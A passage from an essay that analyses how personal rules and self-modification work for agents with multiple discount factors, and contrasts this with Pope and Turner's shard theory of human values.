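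Grouping choices in this way can change what an agent with several horizons decides. The agent with two equally weighted drives, with discount factors of 0.5 and 0.9 and a shared reward, takes 8 now over 10 one step later if the choice comes only once. If it faces the same choice every two steps and believes that it will always choose as it does today, it waits, because taking the smaller reward every time is worth 26.4 and waiting every time is worth 27.0. Waiting is worth more because most of the series lies in the future, where the long-range drive counts for more.

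An exponential agent would gain nothing from this rule, because summing over a series of identical choices multiplies the values of both options by the same number. The rule can also fail if the choice comes up rarely. If it comes up every five steps, always taking the smaller reward is worth 13.9 and always waiting is worth 13.6, so the two-drive agent again takes the smaller reward of 8.

A personal rule works by changing what the agent expects to follow from its present action, and leaves the drives and their reset weights unchanged. It lasts only as long as the agent believes that breaking it once will lead to breaking it again, so the agent can undermine it by finding a reason why today is an exception. According to Ainslie, people respond by preferring clear boundaries that are hard to reinterpret, which can make their behaviour rigid.

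The better an agent is at keeping to personal rules, the less reason it has to modify itself, so it is less likely to approach a single horizon by rewriting its objective. With the one-lapse rule described earlier, a sophisticated work-and-play agent with memory works every day and gets 3.00. Binding itself to the best plan would add only 0.20, whereas the same agent without memory would gain 2.20. If the rule starts tomorrow and allows play today, the agent with memory gets 3.20 and has nothing to gain from binding.

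The two methods also lead to different choices in unanticipated situations. Suppose that on day 20, during a long stretch of work, the agent gets a one-off offer of play worth 5. An agent with a personal rule that doesn't cover such offers accepts, because its play drive still has its full weight, while an agent with frozen weights refuses because its play drive now has almost no weight. Which outcome is better depends on whether today's sum was meant to govern the agent's whole life or only to prevent everyday procrastination.

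### Values without discount factors

All these arguments depend on each drive having a discount factor. Someone replying to the comment on Armstrong's post doubts that his formula describes human decisions well enough to help people who want to change their values. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) gives a different account, in which discount factors aren't basic.

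Pope and Turner suggest that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, so that a person develops many learned influences on behaviour, or *shards*. Each tends to become active in situations like those in which it developed. For example, a child who has often enjoyed juice may acquire a shard that steers it towards juice and is most active when juice is in sight. How much a shard affects a decision depends on what the person perceives and thinks about at the time, so it isn't a reward function that the person applies equally to every possible future.

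This can produce behaviour that looks like time inconsistency. Pope and Turner give the example of someone who avoids the sweets aisle in a supermarket. At home, the shards for health have more influence, and the person plans not to buy sweets. In the aisle, seeing sweets activates another shard, and the plan may fail. Someone who foresees this has reason to avoid the aisle. In the two-drive model, the person would give in because the sweets are close in time, whereas in shard theory the cause is seeing them.

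An experiment could separate the two explanations by keeping the delay constant and changing the cues. Suppose someone can have a sweet in one minute, and it is either on the table or in a closed cupboard. A discount factor gives the sweet the same value in both cases, provided the person knows it is equally available. Shard theory predicts that the person will choose it more often when it is visible. A second test could keep the sweet in view and change only the delay. Both tests could show an effect, since a person might discount the future and also respond to cues.

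An observer could still fit a discount curve to the choices of an agent made of shards, but the curve might change with the situation. A person's choices in the supermarket might fit a steep curve for sweets and a shallow one for money, while the same person's choices at home might fit different curves. None of these curves would be a fixed property of a drive, so we couldn't use their ratios to predict how quickly the drive would fade after self-modification.

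The circumstances of the modification would matter more. An agent that rewrites itself at home, while its interest in sweets is inactive, might remove that interest. If it rewrites itself in the sweets aisle, it might protect the interest or never consider removing it. An agent that could think about both situations at once might preserve some sweets for special occasions. Shard theory doesn't predict that one of these outcomes must occur, and Pope and Turner offer it as a hypothesis about how human values form, with details still unsettled. If it is roughly right, the freezing argument applies to an agent only after something has turned its context-dependent values into a fixed sum with definite discount factors, and how this happens could affect the result more than the factors themselves.
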